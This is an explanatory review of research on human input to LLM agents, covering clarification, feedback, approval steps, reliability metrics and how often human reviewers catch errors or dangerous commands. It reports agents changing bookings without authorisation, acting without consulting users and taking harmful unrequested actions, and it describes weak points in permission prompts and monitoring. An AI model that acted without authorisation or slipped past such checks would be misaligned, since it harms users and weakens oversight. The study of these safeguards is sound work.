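# Human input in LLM agents: what it adds to accuracy, what it costs, and what explanations contribute

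## What does it mean to put a human in the loop of an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It makes a plan, calls tools such as a web search or a booking database, and acts on the results. An agent has a human in the loop if a person supplies information, corrects work or decides on an action at certain points during the run. Other agents run from instruction to result without any human contact.

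The argument for such points is that agents make mistakes. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, point to hallucination (fluent but false output), which does more damage when one action builds on another, and to the harm an unsupervised agent can do in finance or healthcare.

Whether a person can take part in an agent's run depends largely on the software around the model, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the harness in *The Horizon Gap*. The harness consists of the loop that keeps the model running, the tool connections, the memory, and the rules for retrying after a failure. If the model produces a question, it reaches a person only if someone has built a channel for it.

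### One run, from instruction to result

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, a set of 397 test tasks for agents that work with people, use a flight rebooking as their illustration. A customer with a business-class reservation wants the cheapest economy flights on the day after. The opening message gives the day and the wish for a low price, and leaves out the cabin. The run then goes roughly like this:

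1. **Instruction.** The agent receives the request. It can ask about the missing cabin, or the customer can volunteer it.
2. **Plan and lookup.** The agent reads the reservation and searches for flights. These tool calls change nothing, so a mistake is still cheap, and the customer can object to the plan.
3. **Proposal.** The agent has candidate flights. It can show them to the customer, who accepts them or sends the agent back to look again.
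4. **Write.** The agent changes the reservation in the airline's database. It can stop for permission first, and the customer can refuse.
5. **Result.** The customer sees the new booking. A complaint at this point starts a new task, since this one is over.

With no person available, the agent in the example looked up the reservation, kept the business cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. When it could consult the customer, it asked about the cabin, showed the flights, requested permission and made the change correctly. A third version involved the customer more, with three clarifications, two rounds of feedback and two authorisations. It also ended correctly but took 50% more turns. A second language model simulates the customer in HAS-Bench, so the example illustrates the design but may not predict how a real traveller would behave.

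### Clarification, feedback and control

Wu and colleagues group human contributions by what they act on. Clarification fills gaps in the instructions, such as the missing cabin class. Feedback corrects something the agent has already produced, such as a plan, a draft or a shortlist of flights. Control determines whether an action goes ahead, in what form, and who performs it.

Whether a message is control, feedback or clarification depends on its role in the task, not its wording. "Do not send that message" is control if the message is waiting to go out, while a remark that the draft is too informal is feedback. An agent asking which account to use is requesting clarification. Asking the customer to log in is control, because the customer then carries out part of the task.

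Either the human or the agent can start the exchange. In HAS-Bench, the agent's request for input works like a tool call. The run pauses while the software passes the question to the right person, and it resumes once the software has written the answer into the agent's memory, however long the person takes.

Human control over an agent depends heavily on whether the agent has to ask or the person has to step in. Under an approval design, the agent asks before acting and waits until someone answers. When it asks the user, the request is called a permission prompt. Under supervision, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can interrupt it. The designs differ most when the person is distracted, because an agent that needs approval waits, while a supervised agent carries on.

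Even an approval step needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a publishing workflow in which approved text is published, rejected text goes to a separate branch, and a request that times out is passed to a manager (escalation). Approval steps were rare in the 6,003 public templates the paper studied from the automation platform n8n. Only 2.78% had a detectable human approval step between the model's output and an outside action, and in 26.52% the output could reach an outside action with no intermediate check. However, templates are often demonstrations, and companies may add approval steps when they adopt them.

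All of this concerns input during a run. People also give feedback to train models, and the two are easily confused because both are called feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and developers use those preferences to adjust the model, which changes its later behaviour across many tasks. A poor rating for the rebooking may improve some future agent, but it does not move this customer into economy. Feedback can sometimes serve both purposes. Zou and colleagues describe a system that learns a user's standing preferences from the user's edits to its drafts, so that one correction fixes the current text and informs the next.

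### How much say the person has

The same three kinds of input can leave a person with very little authority or nearly all of it. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) proposed a five-level Human Agency Scale, labelled H1 to H5, to describe this range. They built it for a survey of 1,500 American workers. Wu and colleagues used the scale as a setting in their experiments and relabelled the levels A1 to A5.

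| Level | What the task needs, after Shao and colleagues | How the system runs, after Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A1, full automation | The agent handles the whole task alone | No channel to a person is open |
| A2, minimal input | The agent does best with a little human input | The agent seeks clarification or approval at a few key points |
| A3, equal partnership | Person and agent together outperform either alone | All three kinds of input are open during the run |
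| A4, agent-assisted | The agent needs human input to succeed | The person can also step in unasked, and has stronger authority |
| A5, human-driven | The agent cannot function without continuous involvement | The person drives the work and the agent carries out delegated parts |

This scale is based on the person's role, unlike the levels of driving automation, which rank what the machine can do. A higher level is not inherently better. In 45.2% of the 104 occupations surveyed, equal partnership was the level workers most often wanted.

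The two columns differ in that Shao and colleagues describe what a task requires, while Wu and colleagues describe how someone has configured a system. A developer can run a task at A3 even if an agent would have done it well at A1. The original wording of level three also includes a prediction that the pair will do better than either party working alone. Setting a system to A3 does not make that true, so it needs to be tested for each task. Wu and colleagues found gains over A1 for most of their models, though hardly any for the weakest.

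### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks whose final result is correct. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent succeeds when a task is repeated or its conditions change, and how limited its failures are.

Two agents with the same 80% accuracy can need different amounts of human checking. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every try, independent of its other tries, the chance that it succeeds four times in a row is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of its tasks and always fails on the rest will succeed four times in a row on 80% of tasks. A person who knows which tasks this second agent fails can do those by hand, but catching the first agent's failures requires checking everything it does.

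Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a result from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but only 25% when it had to succeed on all of eight tries. If every try at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. The most likely reason for the gap is that tasks differ in difficulty, so the model passed some almost every time and others only about half the time. The 41% above therefore applies to one task with a known success rate, and multiplying a benchmark average by itself will usually underestimate how often an agent succeeds on every try.

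### How errors accumulate

The same multiplication applies within a run. If a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, the agent finishes correctly in 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of its runs. Halving the error rate at each step, so that 99% succeed, raises this to 82%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask instead how long a task an agent can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p, the overall success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent therefore has even odds of finishing a task of roughly 34 steps when p is 98%, and 69 steps when p is 99%. This gain of one percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

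The formula also gives a rough estimate of what a person could add. Suppose a reviewer stops the 20-step run halfway and repairs every error made so far. Only the last ten steps can then spoil the result, so the chance of success is 0.98¹⁰, again 82%. One perfect check at the midpoint helps about as much as halving the error rate of every step, but a real reviewer may miss some errors.

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration. Its estimate can be too pessimistic because agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, or too optimistic because one error can make later ones more likely. To test this, the researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running sum, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The best open model in the main experiment was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% accuracy within 15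 turns. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did later on, even when the length of the record stayed the same. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. An early human correction may therefore help prevent later errors too, but probably less so with current reasoning models than with the models that first showed the problem.

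The number of steps or hours in a task is a poor guide to where an agent will need help unless you also know the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to two hours or more, and gave partial credit. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

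### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where good average performance is not enough. They measure consistency across repeated runs, robustness to reworded requests and failing tools, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety, defined narrowly as how often and how badly the agent breaks operating rules. One of their twelve metrics distinguishes the two 80% agents. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. The agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks scores 1, and the agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36.

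They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times under the same conditions, and did further runs with reworded instructions, injected tool faults and changed data formats. Accuracy rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and a very small one on GAIA.

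Progress was very uneven across the components. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their average success. Most models handled failing tools well. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. For human involvement, the most important result is about confidence on individual tasks. Newer models got better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest got worse. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help a reviewer find the failures.

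The results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The overall score also depends on the choice and weighting of metrics. Rabanser and colleagues also consider a more basic objection, that enough accuracy would make separate measures of reliability pointless because an agent that is always right is automatically consistent. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but answer that agents remain far from it on realistic tasks. That seems right for the models they tested, but the answer is weaker for any kind of task where accuracy approaches 100%.

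How much unreliability people can tolerate in an agent depends on whether someone checks its output before it takes effect. A programmer can read a coding assistant's suggestion and discard it if it is bad, but nobody checks the refunds that an unattended customer-service agent issues before they go out. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may therefore be useful for coding but unacceptable for issuing refunds.

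### Explainability

A person can act as a backstop only if they can tell good work from bad. Explainability is the extent to which a person can find out what the agent did and why. People usually rely on the trace, which is the record of plans, reasoning, actions and screenshots that an agent shows to its user. A trace of the failed rebooking would show that the agent carried over the business cabin, and a customer who read it before the write could have objected. The agent's reasons are harder to establish. It might say that it kept the cabin because nobody had asked for a change, but that may not be why it did so. Faithfulness is the match between an agent's stated reasons and what drove its behaviour.

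Reviewers need an agent's trace more when runs are long, but long traces are also harder to read. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, observe that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers increasingly judge the steps instead. Step-by-step review is harder when the order varies, and Rabanser and colleagues found that across repeated runs, agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders. An agent that follows one fixed sequence is easier to audit, but it may cope less well when something unexpected blocks it.

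Putting a human in the loop raises two questions. Every answer, correction and approval takes someone's time and attention, so the first is how much accuracy a given amount of human effort adds, and when more effort stops being worthwhile. The second is whether an agent must perform less reliably for people to be able to follow and check its work.

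## How much does human input raise an agent's accuracy?

On the 397 tasks of HAS-Bench, the source of the flight rebooking example, agents succeeded an average of 8.4 percentage points more often when they could consult a person than when they worked alone. The change ranged from a gain of 53 points to a loss of 6.5.

### The same tasks with and without a person

Wu and colleagues took tasks from two existing benchmarks and rewrote them so that a person holds something the agent needs, such as a fact, an unstated preference or the authority to approve an action. They ran five models on every task at both A1 (full automation) and A3 (equal partnership), with GPT-4.1 playing the person. A run counted as a success only if it met every requirement of the task.

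The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, first at A1 and then at A3.

| Domain (tasks) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (31) | 16.1 → 9.7 | 3.2 → 9.7 | 6.5 → 16.1 | 12.9 → 6.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Bargaining (27) | 7.4 → 33.3 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 0 → 0 | 18.5 → 22.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Coding (115) | 39.1 → 52.2 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 26.1 → 52.2 | 20.0 → 28.7 | 1.7 → 1.7 |
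| Research (30) | 13.3 → 66.7 | 6.7 → 40.0 | 0 → 0 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Retail (94) | 34.0 → 42.6 | 10.6 → 39.4 | 33.0 → 44.7 | 25.5 → 39.4 | 1.1 → 0 |
| Telecom (100) | 2.0 → 9.0 | 0 → 6.0 | 6.0 → 12.0 | 11.0 → 6.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

The 8.4-point gain is an average over models and domains that weights every domain equally. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.2. Weighting every task equally barely changes the average (8.6 points), but it lowers GPT-4.1's gain to 12.8 points, because the model's large gain in the research domain comes from only 30 tasks. Even with a person available, GPT-4.1 completed only about 36% of the tasks.

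Two of the flat results have different causes. Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a research proposal on 87% of tasks, but the simulated person contributed only 11% of the steps, so the agent mostly finished before consulting anyone. Llama-3.1-8B had plenty of help in coding, where the person contributed 41% of the steps, but it still produced usable output on only 36% of tasks, because an agent must be capable enough to act on an answer to benefit from it.

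With human input, agents also failed some tasks they had completed alone. On the telecom tasks, DeepSeek-V3 completed only two of the 89 tasks it had failed alone and failed seven of the 11 it had completed. In coding, GPT-4.1 completed 24 of the 70 tasks it had failed alone and failed nine of the 45 it had completed. Agents are inconsistent, and Wu and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so some of these changes would probably appear if the same agent repeated the tasks under the same setting.

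Wu and colleagues discarded any scenario that an agent could have completed identically without a person, so the 8.4-point gain is for work designed to need human input. Adding a person to an ordinary workload would probably raise accuracy less.

### Safety on tasks that need authorisation

In 35 of the tasks, the agent must get approval before it takes a protected action, such as changing a booking. A run is safe if the agent takes no protected action without that approval. Access to a person raised the share of safe runs for all five models, by an average of 26.9 percentage points. Wu and colleagues computed this figure from the logs, so it does not depend on a language model's judgement.

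Part of the gain in safety follows from the definition, because an agent at A1 cannot obtain approval and so can be safe only by not taking the protected action. A safe run can still fail, since a customer can authorise the wrong booking. When GPT-4.1 could ask for approval but not for clarification or feedback, every run was safe, but the agent earned only 38.6% of the available credit on these tasks, against 47.4% with all three kinds of input.

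### Does a more active person help more?

At A3 the person mostly waits for questions. Wu and colleagues also tested a version of A4 in which the simulated person both answers questions and volunteers a prepared piece of relevant information at a fixed point in the run. They used GPT-4.1 on coding and research tasks, which an agent can reasonably attempt alone.

Coding success rose from 39.1% at A1 to 52.2% at A3 and 63.5% at A4. Research success rose from 13.3% to 66.7% and then 70.0% across the same levels. Returns clearly diminished in research, but in coding the move from A3 to A4 added 11 points, nearly as much as the 13 from A1 to A3, so this experiment does not support a general rule of diminishing returns.

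The net gains again include some losses. Between A3 and A4, 27 tasks went from failure to success and 13 went from success to failure. In research, eight tasks improved and seven got worse, a net gain of one, while the person's share of the steps doubled from 7% to 14%. Wu and colleagues had a language model review the 13 losses. It attributed six to redundant or distracting information, none to misleading information, and seven to information that arrived too early, so correct, relevant advice can still make an agent fail if it comes at the wrong time.

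### Which kind of input helps

To measure the effects of clarification, feedback and control separately, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with only one available at a time. The table shows the percentage of failures at A1 that became successes.

| What the task needs from people | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the agent cannot look up | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
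| A requirement nobody stated | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Input from several people | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Repeated checking of drafts | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A response to a changed goal | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

Clarification did best where the agent lacked information before it started, and feedback did best where there was a draft to correct or competing wishes to reconcile. When the missing information is a plain fact, feedback is almost as good as clarification, because the person can supply the fact after a failed first attempt. Unstated requirements are harder to recover through feedback. For authorisation, neither clarification nor feedback could replace control. With control alone, 100% of runs were safe, compared with 51% with clarification alone and 54% with feedback alone.

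In every row but the last, one kind of input alone did better than all three together. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra kinds of input bring redundant or badly timed exchanges, but their own partial-credit scores make this doubtful. On that measure, all three together beat each kind alone for missing facts, unstated requirements, changed goals and authorisation. Feedback alone still did better than all three on tasks involving input from several people or repeated checking. The samples are also small, with just 18 changed-goal tasks in the whole benchmark. These results give decent evidence for matching the input to the task, but little evidence that offering more kinds of input does harm.

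### Who the person is

Wu and colleagues gave the simulated person three different personalities in each domain and kept the task, information and permissions the same. In coding, the personalities were a novice who says little, a senior reviewer who gives detailed comments, and an impatient programmer who wants speed. Task success in coding differed by 21.8 points between the best and worst personalities, more than the 13 points GPT-4.1 gained from having a simulated person to work with. The gap was 33.4 points in research and 63.0 in bargaining, where a stubborn negotiator can prevent any agreement, but it stayed below seven in the three customer-service domains.

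The person's share of the steps differed by at most four percentage points between personalities, so measuring how much people contribute would have revealed almost none of this.

The gain also depends on which model plays the person. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 as the agent gained 11.7 points when GPT-4.1 also played the person and 25.0 when DeepSeek-V3 did. Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent gained 3.4 points with itself as the person and 13.4 with GPT-4.1. Every combination showed a gain, and Wu and colleagues conclude that their main results are, if anything, conservative. That is true for GPT-4.1 as the agent, compared with the other simulators they tried. But the results don't show how much a real person would help, because the human reviewers checked whether the scenarios were realistic and didn't check whether the simulated people behaved like real ones.

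### Results with real people

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) ran their agents with both simulated and real people. In the version with real people, 99 participants took part in 150 sessions, 50 each for planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper, and analysing tables of data. They shared a workspace with an agent based on GPT-4o and could send it messages or do parts of the job themselves.

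Afterwards, the participants compared the joint result with one an agent had produced alone from their opening request. They preferred the joint result in 86% of travel sessions (95% confidence interval 76% to 96%), 74% of data sessions (62% to 86%) and 66% of related-work sessions (53% to 79%).

Working with the agent took effort. The average session contained 42 actions and more than 500 words of messages, counting both the participant and the agent. Between 21% and 32% of participants' actions were direct work on the task, such as editing the document or running a search. Satisfaction was lowest for the related-work task, at 3.06 out of 5, where people with firm views about how to organise the literature often had to direct the agent step by step.

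A preference is weaker evidence than a correct answer. The participants were judging work they had helped to make, and the rival agent had seen only their opening request, while the joint result also reflected everything they had said since. Including those later wishes is much of the point of collaborating, but a longer opening request might have produced part of the gain. Outside raters who did not know which result was which would have made the test stronger.

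### What simulated people get wrong

Shao and colleagues also ran the same tasks with simulated people, which gives some idea of how far a simulation can be trusted. Independent annotators who tried to pick out the simulated person were right 56.9% of the time when they made a choice, which is not reliably better than guessing. The agents' mistakes also ranked similarly with real and simulated people, with a correlation of 0.80 across 26 types of error.

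The rates were less similar. Agents acted without first telling or asking the person in 46% of sessions with simulated people and 29% of sessions with real people. They failed to account for the limits of the tools and resources about twice as often with real people (28% against 13%).

Real and simulated participants differed most in persistence. Real participants got a finished result every time. With a simulated person, the GPT-4o agent finished only 73.5% of its travel plans, compared with 87.3% when it worked alone. The finished joint plans scored higher than the solo ones (0.667 against 0.591 out of 1), but if unfinished plans count as zero, the joint plans score lower (0.490 against 0.516). From the simulation alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that collaboration made this agent worse at planning trips.

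Other research is mixed on how well language models simulate people. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) reports that simulated users reproduced the main patterns of behaviour and reasoning from ten published studies of people using assistants. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) cites several studies in which language models failed to match people's ratings, responses and assessments. These findings can be consistent if simulations get the broad pattern right but the quantities wrong. The HAS-Bench gains are best read as good evidence that a certain kind of input helps, but not as a reliable estimate of how many points it would add with real users.

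### Helpers who already know the answer

A simulated user can be too well informed. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an open-source agent system from Microsoft in which users can edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve its actions. Its developers measured the value of human help on 162 questions from GAIA, with language models standing in for the users. The agent, based on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly on its own, 42.6% with a stronger model, o4-mini, as the user, and 51.9% when the user was another GPT-4o with extra information about each question.

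The agent asked the well-informed simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks, about once each time. But the user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. Those answers could in principle account for 18 of the 21.6 points gained. The user's extra information included a human-written plan for solving each question, and such plans often contain the answer. The developers instructed the user not to reveal the answer, but found that it did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent answered.

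They describe the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, not only when asked. Real users do have more chances to help, but few have a worked solution when they ask an agent a question.

Real users also don't always correct the problems they notice. In a study of user experience that did not measure accuracy, the developers watched 12 people use the system for three tasks at once. One participant saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site and trusted it anyway. Another noticed that it had returned only five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. A simulated user instructed to help the agent succeed is unlikely to accept either problem.

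The problem of the informed helper also affects the highest success rate in this literature. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 153 tasks in writing cloud infrastructure templates, the files that specify which servers and databases a provider such as Amazon should set up. On the first attempt, 20.8% to 30.2% of the templates worked. The paper's system, IaCGen, returns error messages to the model and lets it try again. With this system, two Claude models reached 98% within 25 attempts.

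That 98% is an upper bound on what human input would achieve in practice. Every task in the benchmark comes with a working reference template. A person who writes feedback with that template in view can steer the model towards it, but an engineer with a new problem has no such template. Much of the improvement also came from automatic error messages, which brought the six models to between 54.6% and 91.6% within ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues credit human feedback with an improvement of more than 19.5%. Success also means only that the template deploys. Just 25.2% matched what the user had asked for, and 8.4% passed the security checks.

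### When the person does part of the work

In *CowPilot*, by Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), the small model Llama-3.1-8B completed 4% of web tasks alone and 81% with a person. The HAS-Bench results with the same model, however, suggest that human help does not benefit a weak agent.

The gains differ because people could do more of the task themselves in CowPilot than in HAS-Bench, where they mainly answered questions and reviewed work while the agent did most of the task. CowPilot is a browser extension that shows each proposed action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, click through the next few pages and hand control back. With Llama-3.1-8B, the person carried out 4.15 of the 8.92 steps in an average task. The 77-point gain therefore came largely from the person's own work, and the pair still did worse than people working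 without an agent, who completed 89% of tasks.

Collaboration worked much better with a stronger model. GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks alone and 95% with a person, who carried out an average of only 1.14 of the 7.50 steps. Compared with people working alone, people working with GPT-4o were modestly more accurate, by about six percentage points, but carried out far fewer steps themselves (1.14 instead of 9.93).

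However, the evidence is thin. There were only 27 tasks, so six points amounts to fewer than two of them, and the users were three of the researchers, who knew the system and wanted it to work. Counting steps also understates the effort. A user who may have to object within five seconds has to watch every step the agent takes, and the 1.14 figure does not include that attention.

In one small experiment with less expert users, agents with constant human guidance scored slightly lower than agents with none. Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, recruited ten people from a team of young data scientists to guide agents that write software tools for producing survey papers and similar documents. They scored the output by its similarity to real documents. After 60 minutes, the automatic system scored 36.8 and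 the system with constant guidance scored 33.5. Fifty minutes of guidance followed by ten automatic minutes scored 46.9, and an even split scored 42.3.

With three runs per setting, the 3.3-point difference between the first two figures could easily be chance. The advantage of combining the two is larger, and Daull and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. People quickly told the agents things they could otherwise learn only by trial and error, such as which databases were available and where the access keys were. With that information, the agents could produce and test new versions much faster than a person could review them. Wrong advice early on also spread through the later work, as the planted errors did in the running-sum experiment.

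### Do the gains survive stronger agents?

All the agents discussed so far ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much better at working alone. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, roughly twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

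A better agent leaves less for a person to fix. Suppose an agent completes a share a of its tasks alone, and that human input rescues a share r of its failures and breaks a share b of its successes. The gain in accuracy is then

gain = r(1 − a) − ba.

GPT-4.1 completed 39% of the HAS-Bench coding tasks alone. With human input, it completed 34% of the tasks it had failed alone but failed 20% of those it had completed, which gives the observed gain of 13 percentage points. If those two rates stay the same, the gain shrinks as the agent completes more tasks alone. It reaches zero when the agent completes 63% alone, and beyond that point human input lowers accuracy.

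The 63% is not a forecast, because r and b would change too. Part of b is random variation between runs, and a stronger agent should be better at ignoring distracting remarks and using good ones. In HAS-Bench, the average rescue rate rose from 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 28.1% for GPT-4.1, which is why the more capable models mostly gained more. But the published gains cannot be carried over unchanged to current agents, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks cannot gain more than ten percentage points, however good the help.

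As agents improve, the gains from clarification and control should last longer than the gains from feedback on errors. Correcting an agent's mistakes becomes less useful as it makes fewer of them. But even a skilled agent can't determine which cabin a customer wants if the customer has never said, though it may guess well or at least detect that it has to ask. Approval, a form of control, is meant to leave the decision with the customer, so its value depends less on the agent's skill.

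Testing this would require running a late-2026 agent on the same projects with and without a client to consult. The Remote Labor Index tests agents only without a client. *UpBench* (2025) comes closer, since it combines 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork with detailed grading criteria and human feedback. But its jobs are deliberately simple and well defined, the kind of freelance work where a capable agent should need the least help. Upwork also earns its money when clients hire freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that agents do better with human experts.

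Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* tests Claude Opus 4.7, the newest agent in any of these comparisons. Prolific sells access to paid research participants, so it too has a commercial interest in the answer. Prolific had the agent spend about eight hours looking for better ways to fine-tune a small language model on examples of preferred and rejected answers. The agent ran experiments in a loop, keeping or discarding each change according to an automatic score. An untrained model scores 0.500 on this measure, and the agent's final choice scored 0.492.

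A researcher then asked the same model, in a conversation, to review the experiments and propose something the loop had not tried, and briefly checked the proposal. This took about five minutes. The two resulting versions scored 0.628 and 0.648. Prolific also had 305 people compare answers from the different versions without knowing which was which, yielding 1,507 judgements. They preferred the two versions from the conversation to the untrained model 66% and 60% of the time. They preferred the loop's version to the untrained model 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

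That is a large gain for five minutes, but it comes from a single run, which Prolific calls a case study and not a controlled experiment. It is also unclear how much of the gain required a person. The researcher didn't suggest a technique. After about ten experiments, the agent had already listed the method that eventually won, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, as worth trying, but it used the next 40 experiments for other things. Prolific suggests sending the same prompt automatically at intervals, but did not compare this with human prompting. If it worked as well, the gain would come from a better-designed loop and require no human effort during the run.

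## When does a human reviewer fail to help, or make results worse?

A human reviewer who checks an agent's finished work can fix errors, but can also mistake a correct result for an error and change it to a wrong one. The same reviewer may therefore improve a weak agent's results but make a strong agent's results worse.

### Accuracy after review

Suppose an agent gets a share p of its tasks right. The reviewer catches a share d of the errors (the catch rate) and fixes each caught error with probability r. The reviewer also mistakes a share φ of the correct results for errors (the false alarm rate) and makes each of these wrong with probability h.

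A correct result survives unless a false alarm spoils it, which leaves p(1 − φh). The agent's errors make up 1 − p of the tasks, and the reviewer turns a fraction dr of them into correct results. Adding the two gives

accuracy after review = p(1 − φh) + (1 − p)dr.

This expands the earlier formula for the gain from human input. The share of failures that a person rescues is now dr, and the share of successes that a person breaks is φh.

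The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer would affect 1,000 results from agents of different quality. The reviewer catches half the errors (d = 0.5), repairs 80% of those (r = 0.8), raises a false alarm on 5% of correct results (φ = 0.05) and spoils half of the results wrongly flagged (h = 0.5).

| Agent's accuracy | Errors | Errors repaired | Correct results flagged | Correct results spoiled | Accuracy after review |
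|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 86.0% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 48 | 24 | 94.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 50 | 25 | 96.9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but a more accurate agent leaves fewer errors to find and more correct work to spoil. With the 95% agent, about two-thirds of the results the reviewer flags are correct. Review breaks even when the agent's accuracy is p = dr/(dr + φh), which is 94.1% for this reviewer. To improve the results of a 99% agent, the same reviewer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to below about 0.8%.

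The damage from a false alarm depends on the work. Refusing a safe command usually causes a short delay, so h is close to zero, but overruling a correct diagnosis may ruin the result. The formula also counts every error equally. A reviewer who prevents the deletion of a customer database may be well worth having, even if they spoil 24 routine results and lower the agent's accuracy.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

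A catch rate of 50% is an overestimate for permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on the prompts of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

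The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check in which a classifier judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the software check missed, so using both together would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, which suggests that the testers tended to catch the same commands as the check.

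Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Many no longer review individual commands at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful. But the gap is 75 percentage points, so a favourable choice of test commands would have to have skewed the results very heavily for the conclusion to reverse.

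The testers also worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs. A developer who could lose a week of work has more reason to read the prompt, so 13.6% may be too low for people working on their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of habitual approval than it looks. If 3% of commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and so does someone who refuses 3% at random. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that the same users do object when they read what they are asked to approve. But people may reject a plan simply because they want something else, and few people have strong preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder. Distinguishing attention from habit requires planted errors, as in the experiment.

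Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for either the testers or the check, so its figures aren't enough to complete the formula. They show that the testers rarely helped, but not that the testers made results worse. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't change accuracy, but spends time clicking and may give people false confidence.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be working on riskier projects. The comparison also relied on grading by a language model.

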